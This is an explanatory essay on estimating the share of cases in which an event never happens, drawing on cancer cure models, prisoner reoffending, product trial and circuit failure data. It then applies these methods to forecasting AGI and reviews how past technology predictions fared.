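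Some studies are now very large. Maller and colleagues describe one by Engels and others of more than 10.5 million American cancer cases, covering 17 types of cancer. The researchers wanted to know whether cancer survivors should be eligible for organ transplants. For each patient they calculated π / S(t), the probability of cure given the time already survived. They concluded that offering transplants to patients with a high predicted chance of cure is reasonable.

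Too short a follow-up can spoil even a study with good data. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues examine one arm of a trial in acute myeloid leukaemia, counting death, relapse or failure of the first treatment as events. The longest follow-up was about 7.3 years, the event-free survival curve was flat for more than the last year, and doctors generally regard five-year survivors of this disease as cured. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve was still falling. They also cite a reanalysis of six cancer trials at two dates each. The early estimates of average survival from cure models sometimes differed materially from the later ones, and the direction of the difference was unpredictable.

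### People released from prison

Criminologists have the same problem with reoffending. Many former prisoners have not returned to prison a few years after release, but a standard survival model implies that all of them eventually will. Schmidt and Witte tested how much it helps to use a model that includes a never group. They credit Maltz and McCleary with bringing such a model into criminology in 1977.

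Their data cover all 9,457 people released from North Carolina prisons between July 1977 and June 1978. They dropped 130 faulty records and another 4,709 with missing information, usually about alcohol or drug use. They fitted the models to a random 1,540 of the remaining 4,618 people and used the other 3,078 to check the predictions. In April 1984 they searched state records to see who had returned to prison, which gave them 70 to 81 months of observation, whereas most such studies stopped at three years or sooner.

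The hazard of return rose and then fell quickly. Schmidt and Witte fitted five families of curves, each with and without a never group. For each fit, they measured the largest gap at any time between the share of the 3,078 people predicted to have returned and the share who actually had.

| Type of curve | Largest gap, no never group | Largest gap, with a never group | Predicted return within 25 years, no never group |
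|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7.9 points | 2.4 points | 94% |
| Weibull | 4.9 points | 1.7 points | 89% |
| Lognormal | 3.7 points | 0.5 points | 78% |
| Log-logistic | 4.0 points | 1.1 points | 78% |
| Laguerre | 2.0 points | 2.1 points | 52% |

Adding one parameter to the lognormal cut its largest error from 3.7 points to half a point. The extended model estimated that 45% would eventually return and 55% never would. In the fitting sample, 36.6% had already returned, so the model predicted that about another 8% of the sample would return later.

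Adding a never group did not improve the predictions of the Laguerre curve, which combines an exponential with a polynomial and is flexible enough to flatten by itself. Good predictions depended on the curve being able to flatten, and adding a never group was the simplest way to allow that.

The 3,078 people left prison in the same year as the others, and the researchers followed them for the same period, so the half-point error measures how well the model predicts other people over six years. It gives little evidence about years seven to thirty, and the 45% depends on those years. Schmidt and Witte support the 45% with a few earlier studies that followed offenders for very long periods, which made an eventual rate of about one half seem reasonable. Those studies matter more for the never share than the table does.

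"Never" has a narrow meaning here too. The records covered only North Carolina prisons, so a man who went to prison in Virginia, or who died, counts as never returning. Schmidt and Witte thought that few people went to prison elsewhere, but that former prisoners died at a considerably higher rate than the general population. The 55% therefore includes some people who died before they could return.

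They then let characteristics affect whether and when a person returned separately. With a lognormal curve for the dates, age, earlier imprisonments, time served and alcohol problems had significant effects on both. Race, sex and hard drug use affected only whether a person returned, and the type of offence, such as a property crime, affected only how soon. With an exponential curve, however, age, earlier imprisonments and alcohol problems no longer had significant effects on timing. The lognormal fitted better, which is a reason to prefer its results, but the findings about which characteristics affected whether and which affected when were less stable than the overall rate.

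The largest gap also depended on whether individual characteristics affected the dates or the never share. When they affected only the dates, and everybody had the same never share, the gap was 3.4 points, no better than the 3.0 points of a model without a never group. When they affected only the never share, it was 0.6 points.

The predictions for individuals were much weaker. Schmidt and Witte predicted that the 1,127 people in the test sample with the highest estimated risk would return, but 532 of them did not, a false positive rate of 47%. Among the 31 people with the highest estimated risk, 84% returned, compared with 6.5% of the 31 with the lowest. These predictions were better than those in earlier work, but Schmidt and Witte still considered them too inaccurate to justify keeping people in prison. The model could predict to within a percentage point what share of the 3,078 people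 would return and still leave the outcomes of most individuals uncertain.

### Shoppers who never try a product

A company that launches a new cereal wants to know how many households will ever buy it, and most never will. In 1960, Fourt and Woodlock proposed a simple model for groceries. It assumes that only a limited share of households will ever try the product, and that in each period a constant fraction of the eventual triers who remain try it for the first time. In continuous time this is the mixture model with a constant hazard, the same model as Forecast A but with weeks instead of years and a much larger never share.

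Marketing researchers later published many rival models, with little systematic understanding of which worked best and when. To address this, Hardie, Fader and Wisniewski (1998) compared eight of them on 19 data sets in *An empirical comparison of new product trial forecasting models*. Hardie, Fader and Zeithammer (2003) concluded in *Forecasting new product trial in a controlled test market environment* that it is "critically important to capture consumer heterogeneity", the differences between households in how readily they buy. Adding outside influences on purchases also improved accuracy, especially for models fitted to fewer than 20 weeks of data.

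The crudest way to model differences between households is to assume that some never try a product and the rest all buy at the same rate. A model can instead give every household its own purchase rate, with many rates close to zero but none exactly zero. Modelers usually draw these rates from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers.

These two choices can fit the same test-market data but give different long-run forecasts for the product. In the first model below, 20% of households will ever try the product, at a hazard of 5% a week. In the second, trial rates vary across households according to a gamma distribution, chosen so that the share who have tried the product matches the first model at weeks 12 and 24.

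| Weeks after launch | Tried it: 80% never try | Tried it: every household has its own rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 24 | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| 52 | 18.5% | 20.6% |
| 104 | 19.9% | 26.9% |
| 520 | 20.0% | 41% |

A never-trier term should therefore help a model that otherwise treats all households as identical, and add less to one that already lets them differ. A company can find out which forecast to trust fairly easily, because it has thousands of households in the test market and the two forecasts are seven points apart after two years. The ten-year figures matter less commercially, and the company may have changed the recipe by then.

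### Circuits that were never going to fail

In electronics the never share is often above 99%. Meeker (1987), in *Limited failure population life tests*, notes that manufacturing defects cause many failures of electronic components. A small proportion of parts have a defect that a simple inspection can't find but that will eventually make them fail. The other parts have virtually no chance of failing under controlled conditions, so engineers can estimate the proportion of defective parts from a laboratory test of limited length.

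His example was a batch of 4,156 integrated circuits, which the manufacturer ran at 80°C and 80% relative humidity to speed up failure. Twenty-five failed in the first 100 hours, and three more failed later, the last at 593 hours. The test continued to 1,370 hours, about eight weeks, without another failure. Dividing 28 by 4,156 gives a defective share of 0.67%, with a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points. The likelihood estimate is practically the same, because the defective circuits fail so early that almost none would still be working after 1,370 hours.

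*Defective Subpopulation Distributions*, a page from the makers of the statistics program JMP, advises running a test long enough to tell "many units failing slowly" from "a small fraction failing rapidly". If a small fraction fail rapidly, a factory can remove the bad parts with a few days of testing before shipping, but if many fail slowly, customers will see a steady flow of failures.

Engineers can sometimes fill the gap with outside knowledge. Trindade (2021) analyzes 58,133 components, most of them tested for only 48 hours. He assumes that nearly 99% of defective parts fail within 48 hours and practically all within 168 hours. He attributes any later failures to other causes, such as rough handling. The 224 recorded failures then imply about 227 defective parts, or 0.39% of the total. If only 50% of defective parts failed within 48 hours, the estimated share would be nearly twice as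 large.

That last step shows that the never share depends on the kind of failure being counted, since even a circuit without defects eventually wears out. ICMC-USP's *Palestras e Seminários*, a University of São Paulo seminar listing, describes a later extension of Meeker's model that includes both early failures from defects and later failures from wear in each population. The extension also pools information across similar groups of devices, so it can produce estimates even when there are more parameters than failures.

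### What the first AGI lacks

The studies above differ in almost every other way, but their circumstances were similar. Each had many comparable cases. In Boag's breast cancer data, the leukaemia trial and the circuit test, the survival curve visibly stopped falling before the data ran out, and the North Carolina hazard had dropped a long way. Outcomes were also known soon enough to correct a bad model, within weeks for the circuits and within about ten years for the slowest of the cancers.

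The first AGI is a single case. Before it exists, the whole data set is one waiting case, which contributes

π + (1 − π) S_u(t).

Until AGI arrives, the likelihood contribution never decreases as π grows, whatever the distribution of dates, because S_u(t) is at most 1. The best-fitting never share is therefore 100%. On the day AGI arrives, the contribution becomes (1 − π) f_u(t), which is largest when π is zero, so the best-fitting never share drops to 0%. Waiting longer never produces an intermediate estimate such as 20%.

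A forecaster can arrive at a never share of 20% only by starting with an initial never share and adjusting it. Under Forecast A, ten years without the event raise the never share from 20% to 29%, but that calculation requires the 20% and the 5% hazard as inputs. In the circuit test, the never share and hazard could be estimated from data on 4,156 circuits.

A single case can't show a plateau, because its survival curve stays at 100% until the event and then falls to zero. A long flat stretch for AGI would fit both a late arrival and no arrival, whereas a flat stretch in the prison data comes from thousands of people, most of whom could have returned to prison and did not.

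The long wait for an outcome is less of an obstacle in principle, but it keeps forecasters from learning from their mistakes. A cereal company that uses the wrong model finds out within two years and does better with the next launch. The AI panel's question about AGI runs to 2100, so an expert who gives a poor estimate of the never share may not live to find out.

To get more cases, a forecaster could pool AGI with other technologies that people once predicted and count how many arrived. This would supply many cases and decades of observation, but flying cars, fusion power and AGI are much less alike than circuits from one production line, and the estimated never share would depend on which technologies the forecaster included. Even with a good group, the forecaster could still be wrong about AGI. Schmidt and Witte knew the overall rate at which former prisoners returned and had records of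 each person's age, past and habits, but they were wrong about nearly half of those they expected to return.

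## Why never cannot be told apart from very late arrival

An event that has not happened yet may never happen or may only be late. To separate the two possibilities, analysts can assume a formula for the dates or watch for so long that hardly any late events can be left. Either method can go wrong, even with a lot of data, and for a single event such as AGI, watching for longer barely helps.

### A never share that comes from a formula

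Suppose a study follows a large group of cases that behave exactly like Forecast A and stops after 20 years. By year 10, 31.5% of the cases have had the event, and by year 20, 50.6% have. The survival curve is still falling steeply and about half the cases have not had the event, but an analyst who knows that the hazard given arrival is constant can still find the share that never will. With a constant hazard, the share of events by year 20 divided by the share by year 10 equals 1 + x, where x is the fraction of susceptible cases (those that will eventually have the event) still waiting at year 10. Here 50.6 / 31.5 = 1.606, so x is 0.606, and 39.4% of the susceptible cases have the event in the first ten years. Those events amount to 31.5% of all cases, so the susceptible cases are 31.5 / 39.4 = 80% of the total and the never share is 20%.

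Statisticians call a never share identifiable when only one value fits. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues separate two meanings of this. The first concerns only the formula and requires that no two never shares produce the same survival curve over all time. They credit Hanin and Huang with showing that mixtures meet this requirement when they use the usual curves for the susceptible cases, such as the Weibull, gamma and lognormal. The second concerns the data, which stop at some date.

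The calculation above works only if the analyst has the right formula. Suppose instead that every case will have the event, but each has its own rate, as in the model of shoppers with different purchase rates. One such survival curve, S(t) = (1 + t/58.8)^(−2.41), matches Forecast A at years 10 and 20 and stays within a fifth of a percentage point of it throughout the first 20 years. After a century, 9% of these cases are still waiting, compared with 20.5% under A, and the share still waiting keeps falling toward zero. An analyst with 20 years of data would need an enormous sample to distinguish the two curves, and would estimate the never share at 20% or 0% depending on the formula.

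Researchers can sometimes estimate how groups differ even when they cannot estimate what share of each group will never have the event. Bremhorst and Lambert prove this for the promotion-time model, in which the first of several hidden triggers causes the event. Even if observation is too short, the data determine the effects of the characteristics, though not the whole model, as long as no characteristic affects both the number of triggers and their speed. Researchers could then learn that a drug halves the expected number of triggers without learning how many patients it cures.

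### A never share that comes from watching long enough

In 1992 the statisticians Maller and Zhou set out the condition under which an analyst can do without a formula. Let τ_F be the latest date at which a susceptible case can have the event, and let τ_G be the longest time for which the study can observe anyone. Follow-up is sufficient if

τ_F ≤ τ_G.

Every susceptible case then has a chance to have its event before the study ends, and the final level of the Kaplan-Meier curve approaches the true never share as the sample grows. If the condition fails, the late cases cannot be distinguished from the never cases in the data. In the 20-year study above, the curve would end at 49.4%, more than twice the true never share.

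Nobody observes τ_F, so Maller and Zhou proposed a test. The analyst measures the gap between the last event and the end of observation, then counts the events in an equally long stretch just before the last event. If that stretch had many events and the gap had none, the events have probably run out.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues use a leukaemia trial with 261 patients as their example. The last event came 4.60 years after the patient entered the trial, and the longest observation was 7.28 years, a gap of 2.68 years. In the 2.68 years before the last event, 19 of the 261 patients had an event. The original test uses this count to calculate a probability, (1 − 19/261)^261, which is about three in a billion. Anything below 5% counts as evidence that follow-up was long enough.

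The original test is too easy to pass, because three events in the stretch are enough to bring the probability below 5%, whatever the size of the study. Maller and colleagues later worked out how the count varies by chance, and their revised test requires ten events. The leukaemia trial passes that test too. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues add a check by Selukar and Othus, which compares the estimated fraction of susceptible patients still without an event at the end of the study with the survival of the whole group. These are 0.2% and 32.3%, a ratio of 0.6%, well under the recommended limit of 5%. The estimated cured share of 32%, with an interval of 27% to 38%, is about as trustworthy as such estimates can be.

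Mudunkotuwa and colleagues also recommend asking doctors, before any test, whether a cure is plausible and how late relapses can come. A group of 48 transplant patients shows why passing the numerical checks isn't enough. The checks did not support a cure model when the researchers used all the data, up to 1.6 years, but did when they cut the data off at one year, even though that left less follow-up. Active monitoring had ended at one year, and the quality of later reports may have differed.

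### "Practically sufficient" follow-up

Taken literally, Maller and Zhou's condition fails for every curve that has no last possible date. A constant hazard of 5% a year has none, so no study of cases like Forecast A could ever last long enough. Relapse after 20 years is very rare in many cancers, but it isn't impossible. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2024) therefore uses a weaker condition, which calls follow-up "practically" sufficient if the chance that a susceptible case has its event after the study ends is below a small tolerance, such as 1%. With a 1% tolerance, a study of cases like Forecast A would have to last 92 years.

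Their test starts from the assumption that follow-up is too short, with more than 1% of the susceptible cases' events still to come. Those events must happen between the end of the study and some later date after which the event is practically impossible. If the density of events no longer rises once the study ends, that many events can remain only if the density at the end of the study is at least a certain minimum. The analyst estimates the density at that point and accepts the follow-up as long enough only if the estimate is clearly below the minimum.

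But the analyst has to supply the later date. Yuen and Musta tried the test on 1,233 breast cancer patients from a US registry, all diagnosed in 1992 and followed for up to 29 years. About 24% died of the disease, the last of them only six months before observation ended.

| Tolerance | Deaths practically stop by year 30 | Deaths practically stop by year 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Not shown to be sufficient | Not shown to be sufficient |
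| 2.5% | Sufficient | Not shown to be sufficient |

After 29 years of data on more than a thousand people, the estimated share of people who never have the event is supported under only one of four sets of assumptions. The original test did worse on the same records. It indicated that follow-up was sufficient when Yuen and Musta cut the data off at 320 months, but not when they cut it off at 340 months. If events really have run out, longer observation should not reverse that conclusion.

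Results were clearer for a second group of 286 breast cancer patients, for whom every test that Yuen and Musta applied supported sufficient follow-up. The last relapse or death came at 80 months, 152 patients were still under observation after that, and observation ran to 171 months. When the data were cut off at 130 months, however, their preferred test at the 1% tolerance no longer supported sufficient follow-up, even though 50 months had passed without an event.

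Pooling groups can hide that follow-up is too short for the slower ones. Suppose half of the susceptible patients have a hazard of 1 a year and the other half a hazard of 2. After four years, 0.9% of all susceptible patients are still waiting, which meets the 1% tolerance, but 1.8% of the slower half are. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom, 2025) uses the same two groups to make this point, but its three-year study is too short for the example to work, because 2.6% of the pooled patients would still be waiting.

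They propose two ways to test several groups. An analyst can require every group to pass, or test only the group least likely to have been followed for long enough. In simulations with four groups, each followed until only 0.1% of the susceptible cases were left, the first method passed 32% of studies and the second passed 79%, but the second also gave more false passes in borderline cases. They then applied both methods to 2,994 leukaemia patients from the US registry, divided by sex and by whether they were under 60 at diagnosis. Observation lasted at most 71 months, and the last leukaemia deaths in the four groups came at 64 to 66 months. Neither method showed that follow-up was sufficient. The trial above studied the same disease, but its events stopped well before observation did.

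### Thirty thousand patients and seven years

A large sample does not make up for short follow-up. In *A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-Up Time*, Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) analyse 30,743 men diagnosed with prostate cancer between 2016 and 2022. Of these, 2,350 had died of it, and the longest observation was 6.9 years. The Kaplan-Meier curve ended at 82.6%. An analyst who took that final level as the never share would conclude that about 83% of these men will never die of prostate cancer.

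Silva-Resende and colleagues fitted a mixture model with a Weibull curve for the susceptible men and estimated a never share of 76.9%. The 5.7-point gap was larger than chance would usually produce if follow-up had been sufficient. On their fitted curve, about 31% of the men who will eventually die of the disease were still alive at 6.9 years.

They then used the curve to calculate how long researchers would have to wait for survival to approach the never share. The curve comes within five points of that share after 8.8 years, within one point after 16.9 years and within half a point after 20.2 years. It takes 27.1 years until only 0.5% of the susceptible men have still not had the event. These times roughly agree with long studies in which men were still dying of prostate cancer after 15 to 20 years.

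The second example covers only 78 women with triple-negative breast cancer. The last death came at 61 months, and the longest observation was 163 months. The Kaplan-Meier curve ended at 62.4%, and the fitted never share was 62.2%. The never share is much more secure here than in the prostate data, which has 400 times as many patients, because deaths from this cancer rarely come late.

The method treats follow-up as sufficient unless the data show otherwise, so a small study can pass for lack of evidence. In one of the simulations, about 21% of the susceptible cases had not yet had the event when observation stopped. With 100 patients and a true never share of one half, the test failed to detect this insufficient follow-up 29% of the time. Yuen and Musta instead presume that follow-up is insufficient until the data show otherwise, because wrongly assuming sufficient follow-up does more harm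 than wrongly doubting it. A more basic weakness is that the extra years are calculated by extending the Weibull formula far beyond the data, and Silva-Resende and colleagues warn that a wrong formula would affect them. *Cure rate estimation with insufficient follow-up* and similar work try to correct the never share instead of waiting, but any correction depends on an assumption about dates that nobody has observed.

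### When a small hazard remains

Doctors considered advanced follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing blood cancer, incurable because relapses kept coming. In *Treatment of Follicular Lymphoma With CHOP and Anti-CD20 Therapy*, Shadman, LeBlanc and colleagues (2026) followed 531 patients for a median of 15.5 years. The yearly rate of progression, including deaths, fell from 6.8% in the first five years to 2.3% in years 5 to 10, 1.1% in years 10 to 15, and 0.6% in years 15 to 20.

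The main model put the cured share at 42%, and a more flexible model of a different form put it at 48%. Scans were no longer compulsory after seven years, so doctors may have missed some later progressions. Assuming they missed half of those after year 10 lowered the estimate to 34%.

If the rate of 0.6% a year continued unchanged, about 11% of the remaining patients would progress in the next 20 years, and all of them would eventually. The data can't exclude this. Shadman and colleagues avoid this problem by defining cure as no chance of recurrence "during a patient's expected lifespan". Half of the patients were past their early fifties when they joined, so this horizon is a few decades, most of which the study has covered. The data can therefore nearly settle whether "never" is true in this sense, but forecasts of a technology have no such natural end.

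### A against B

Forecast A gives some probability to the event never happening, and forecast B differs only in giving that share a very small hazard instead. An analyst could tell them apart with enough independent cases. If the cases really followed A, the evidence for A over B could be expected to reach odds of 20 to 1 after about 5,500 cases watched for a century each, or about 80 watched for 500 years each.

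A single event gives the analyst one survival record. The natural way to compare the forecasts on it is the likelihood ratio, the probability A gave to what has happened so far divided by the probability B gave to it. As long as the event has not happened, this is S_A(t) / S_B(t). At 100 years, A gave 0.2 + 0.8 e^(−5) = 20.5% to a century without the event, and B gave 0.8 e^(−5) + 0.2 e^(−0.05) = 19.6%. The ratio is 1.05 and its natural logarithm is 0.049, which is also the amount by which B's log penalty exceeds A's.

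| Years without the event | Probability under A | Probability under B | Ratio, A to B | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.5% | 68.4% | 1.001 | 0.0015 |
| 50 | 26.6% | 26.1% | 1.02 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 20.5% | 19.6% | 1.05 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 12.1% | 1.65 | 0.50 |
| 6,000 | 20.0% | 1.0% | 20 | 3.0 |

Someone who starts out thinking the two forecasts are equally likely to be right would give A a 51% probability after a century without the event and 62% after a millennium. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of A would take about 6,000 years.

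The pace is slow because, after the first century or two, the 5% hazard contributes almost nothing and the forecasts differ only by B's slow hazard. A then gives continued waiting a constant 20% probability, while B's probability for it shrinks by 0.05% a year, so the log ratio grows by 0.0005 a year. Reaching ln(20), or about 3.0, takes 3.0 / 0.0005 = 6,000 years. With a slow hazard of 0.005%, it would take 60,000 years. For any finite wait, a forecaster can pick a slow hazard low enough that the wait barely helps to distinguish the two forecasts.

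A forecast with no never share can match A exactly for a century. It follows A's curve up to year 100 and puts the remaining 20.5% on year 101. The likelihood ratio between the two forecasts is exactly 1 until year 101, so no observation made in the first hundred years favors A. The forecast without a never share is implausible only because of what people believe about the world.

The 1% tolerance that works for cancer studies does not help here either. Under A, it is met after 92 years. B has no never group, so the event must eventually happen, but the probability that it is still to come falls below 1% only after about 6,000 years. To know which period applies, the analyst would already have to know whether the slow arrivals exist.

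### What quiet years do to each forecast

A century without the event barely favours A over B, but it raises A's probability that the event never happens from 20% to 97%, while B's stays at zero.

| Years without the event | A: chance of never | B: chance of never | B: weight on the 0.05% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 10 | 29% | 0% | 29% |
| 50 | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| 100 | 97% | 0% | 97% |

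After a century without the event, a forecaster who started with A would say that it will almost certainly never happen, while one who started with B would say that it certainly will, probably after more than a thousand years. Both would have updated correctly on the same evidence.

The last column shows where the rise comes from. A century of waiting rules out almost all the futures in which the event arrives at the 5% hazard, so the probability shifts to the other futures. In A the event never happens in those futures, and in B it happens very late. The waiting is strong evidence against an early arrival, but the choice between "never" and "very late" was an assumption made at the start.

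The size of the rise also depends on the assumed dates. If A's hazard given arrival were 1% a year instead of 5%, fifty quiet years would raise its never share from 20% to only 29%, instead of 75%. A single event gives the forecaster little help in choosing between 1% and 5%, so a 75% chance of never mostly reflects that choice.

Someone who gives A and B equal probability starts with a 10% probability that the event never happens. If it still hasn't happened, that probability rises to 50% after a century and 62% after a thousand years. It climbs quickly while the early dates pass without the event, then nearly stops at the odds the person originally gave to A against B.

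Doctors make the same calculation for patients. *Quantifying statistical cure in unresectable locally advanced esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* reports a cure model of US registry patients with this cancer of the gullet. It estimates that 10.8% of patients were cured at the start, compared with about 40% of those still alive after five years and more than 80% of those alive after nine. Whether any given survivor was cured was not observed. The percentages rise because most of the uncured patients die early. Doctors can check these estimates by seeing how many nine-year survivors die of the disease in years 10 to 15, but a forecaster of a single event cannot make a similar check.

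### Only an arrival is conclusive

If the event happens, the probability that it will never happen drops to zero that day, whatever it was before. No period without the event, however long, can raise that probability to 100%. Under forecast A, it passes 99.9% after 166 years, and even that depends on having ruled out forecasts like B beforehand.

An arrival rules out "never", but it need not discredit A, which gave the event an 80% chance of happening. An arrival in year 10 favours B by a likelihood ratio of only 1.004, and one in year 50 by 1.03. The ratio is 1.35 in year 100 and more than 20 from about year 180 onwards, because A assigns almost no probability to arrivals that late. If B is right, there is an 18% chance that the event arrives after year 180, so decisive evidence for B could come within a few centuries, while decisive evidence for A takes 6,000 years.

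As a result, people unevenly score claims that something will never happen. Those who said a machine would never do something appear in lists of bad predictions once a machine does it, but there is no date on which a correct prediction of "never" can be confirmed.

### What can settle "never" early

Waiting isn't the only source of information. A proof of impossibility settles the question at once. For over two thousand years, geometers tried to divide any given angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass. Their failures were some evidence that it could not be done, but they fitted equally well with the idea that nobody had found the trick yet. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such construction exists, and the chance of never became 100%. (A conjecture can be settled in the other direction by a single counterexample, which is the mathematical version of an arrival.)

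Such a proof applies only to the cases its definition includes. Greek mathematicians knew how to trisect an angle using a ruler with two marks on it. A proof that some kind of machine can't match human workers would likewise leave open whether other kinds could. Even a complete proof would settle the question only for those who accept its premises, and outside mathematics these include claims about the physical world that could be wrong.

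The other way is for something to end all further attempts. A lymphoma patient who dies in a road accident before relapsing will never relapse, and this is one of the few cases in which anyone can record a "never". Shadman and colleagues counted 171 deaths, 100 of them from causes other than lymphoma, and treated death from another cause without progression as a competing risk.

A technology will never arrive only if something permanently prevents it. If humanity dies out before anybody has built AGI, then humans will never build it, although nobody would be left to record the result. A ban, a war or an economic collapse only delays arrival, perhaps by a very long time, because a later generation can lift the ban or rebuild the industry. Such events therefore move a forecast towards B instead of raising its never share. Unless the question has an end date, a forecaster who counts every long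 interruption as "never" will set the never share too high.

### Whether an untestable share means anything

One might object that if no finite wait is long enough to tell "never" from "in 2,000 years", the 20% in Forecast A is meaningless and a forecaster should leave it out.

Leaving it out turns Forecast A into Forecast C and changes the probability for every date. The chance of arrival within 50 years rises from 73% to 92%. People can test these probabilities. If the event has not happened after 50 years, the likelihood ratio favours A over C by 3.2 to 1, and after 91 years it reaches 20 to 1. With many forecasts, the test takes much less time. Somebody who made 100 forecasts like C about unrelated events would expect about 39 of them to happen within ten years, compared with 31 for forecasts like A. One decade could therefore give a fair indication of which is closer.

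If A's probability of "never" doubled to 40% and its distribution of dates conditional on arrival stayed the same, its chance of arrival within ten years would fall from 31.5% to 23.6%. That difference matters to a planner making decisions in the next decade, even if no one can ever confirm a "never".

The objection is right about a narrower point. B gives nearly the same probabilities as A for the next century, so the tests that favour A over C favour B over C almost equally. After 91 years without the event, B's advantage over C is about 19 to 1. People now alive can test whether about 20% of the probability lies beyond the period in which the event would normally be expected, but they have no practical way to test how much of that 20% belongs to "never" and how much to a date such as the year 4000.

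The distinction between never and very late arrival still has meaning, because the event either will happen at some time or won't, and a proof of impossibility could show that it won't. But a forecaster who gives one number for "never" is making two claims with very different support. The first is that the event may well not happen this century, and evidence from the coming decades can bear on it. The second is that the event will then not happen in any later century, and this has to rest on a cause that would make the event impossible or end the attempts for good.

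## What past technology predictions say about how often things never arrive

Years without an event can't show that it will never happen. A forecaster can instead check what share of previously predicted inventions never arrived, much as a hospital looks at the outcomes of earlier patients. Predicted inventions are harder to classify than patients, though, because each can be in any of four states.

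| State of the prediction | Example | Contribution to the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived | Powered flight, in 1903 | (1 − π) f_u(t) |
| Ruled out by proof or physical law | Perpetual motion | π |
| Abandoned though possible | Spaceships driven by nuclear explosions | π + (1 − π) S_u(t) |
| Still pending | Commercial fusion power | π + (1 − π) S_u(t) |

A hospital has no counterpart to the ruled-out cases, which count as a full never.

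Abandoned cases are easy to mistake for ruled-out ones. In the 1950s and 1960s, American engineers worked on Project Orion, a spaceship propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in space, and the project ended in 1965. No law of physics rules out such a ship, and a later government could leave the treaty and restart the work, so Orion contributes the same term as a pending case.

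### Experts who said it couldn't be done

In an editorial on 9 October 1903, just after a flying machine had failed, the *New York Times* guessed that mathematicians and mechanics might take one million to ten million years to build one that worked. Orville Wright flew ten weeks later. His brother Wilbur recalled saying in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years.

Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in September 1933 that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in 1942, and a Soviet power station was supplying electricity to a grid by 1954.

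Rutherford was right about the method he knew, because firing particles at atoms used far more energy than it released. Fission was still unknown, and his mistake was to extend his judgement to every other method, including those nobody had found yet.

People retell these stories because the expert was wrong, and they forget the experts who correctly dismissed a hopeless machine. The stories are good evidence that an expert's "never" can be wrong, but not of how often it is. To estimate that, a forecaster needs a list of predictions written down in advance, with none removed afterwards.

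### What a panel expected in 1964

One of the earliest such lists comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people. Of these, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, including 42 RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on science, population, automation, space, war and weapons, answered four rounds of questions, spaced about two months apart. Between rounds, respondents saw how the group had answered and some of the reasons, and could change their answers. This is the Delphi method, which replaces a meeting with anonymous questionnaires so that eminent or persuasive people have less sway.

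For each development, respondents estimated the year by which it was as likely as not to have happened, or answered "never". Strictly, "never" is correct only if the never share is at least 50%, so someone who held Forecast A should have given a date. A respondent could correctly answer "never" and still see a 45% chance of arrival.

The median answer was "never" for a military force on the Moon and for a strategic fleet in orbit around the Sun, and neither exists today. At least a quarter of the science panel said "never" to a direct electrical link between brain and computer that would extend a person's intelligence, but a quarter of that panel is only three or four people. Paralysed patients now control computers through implanted electrodes, which is at least a first step toward such a link.

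A minority of the science panel thought that doctors might never correct hereditary defects by modifying genes, because this would mean intervening in the embryo, which doctors couldn't reach. In 2023 British and American regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that edits the patient's own blood stem cells, years after birth. Like Rutherford, the minority had considered only one way of reaching the goal.

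Rewording a question could also change "never" to a date. The automation panel first estimated when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". Gordon and Helmer then asked instead about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the upper quartile moved to 2025. When they added that "comprehends" meant only the ability to answer printed questions, the upper quartile moved to 2000. The respondents had also seen one another's answers by then, which may explain part of the change.

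The science panel's final chart lists 31 breakthroughs in order of their median dates. The table groups them by what exists in late 2026, though another person would group a few differently.

| Median date given in 1964 | Arrived | Doubtful | Not arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 or earlier (20 items) | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| After 2000, or never (11 items) | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The items that have arrived include desalination, oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automatic translation. The four early items that have not arrived are fusion power, control of regional weather, general immunisation against bacteria and viruses, and sea farming that yields a fifth of the world's food. The doubtful items include lasers "in X and Gamma ray region", of which only the X-ray kind exists, and profitable mining of the ocean floor, which companies do for diamonds but hardly for anything else.

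The panel's dates were informative, since everything that clearly arrived came from the first 20 items. But the panel was overconfident. Gordon and Helmer also asked for the year by which respondents were 90% sure each event would have happened. For events with an even-odds date by 2000, that year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-odds date. Anyone who names such a year is implying at most a 10% chance that the event never happens. Nearly all of those years have now passed, so about 18 of the 20 events should have happened, but between 11 and 16 did, depending on the doubtful cases.

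The missing items may be late rather than impossible. The panels also made the opposite error. They expected the world population to reach 8 billion by 2100, and Bauman notes in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's own look back, that this was about 80 years too late.

If all 14 missing items count as never arriving, the never rate for the list is 45%. If only the ruled-out items count, the rate is at most about 6%, because only gravity control and telepathy could plausibly be called ruled out, and nobody has proved either impossible.

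### Fusion and flying cars

Fusion power is the best-known of the missing items. The science panel's median date for it was 1986, and three quarters of the panel expected it by 2000. If the 1.8 rule applied to fusion, the panel was 90% sure fusion power would arrive by about 2004. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fusion target after its lasers delivered 2.05, but the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. As of late 2026, no power plant sells fusion electricity.

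The Sun runs on fusion, so no physical law rules it out, but commercial fusion could still never arrive if other sources of electricity always stay cheaper. A forecaster who is certain that engineers will build a working fusion plant could therefore assign a sizeable probability to commercial fusion never arriving. Many past predictions were about things that people could make but turned out not to want.

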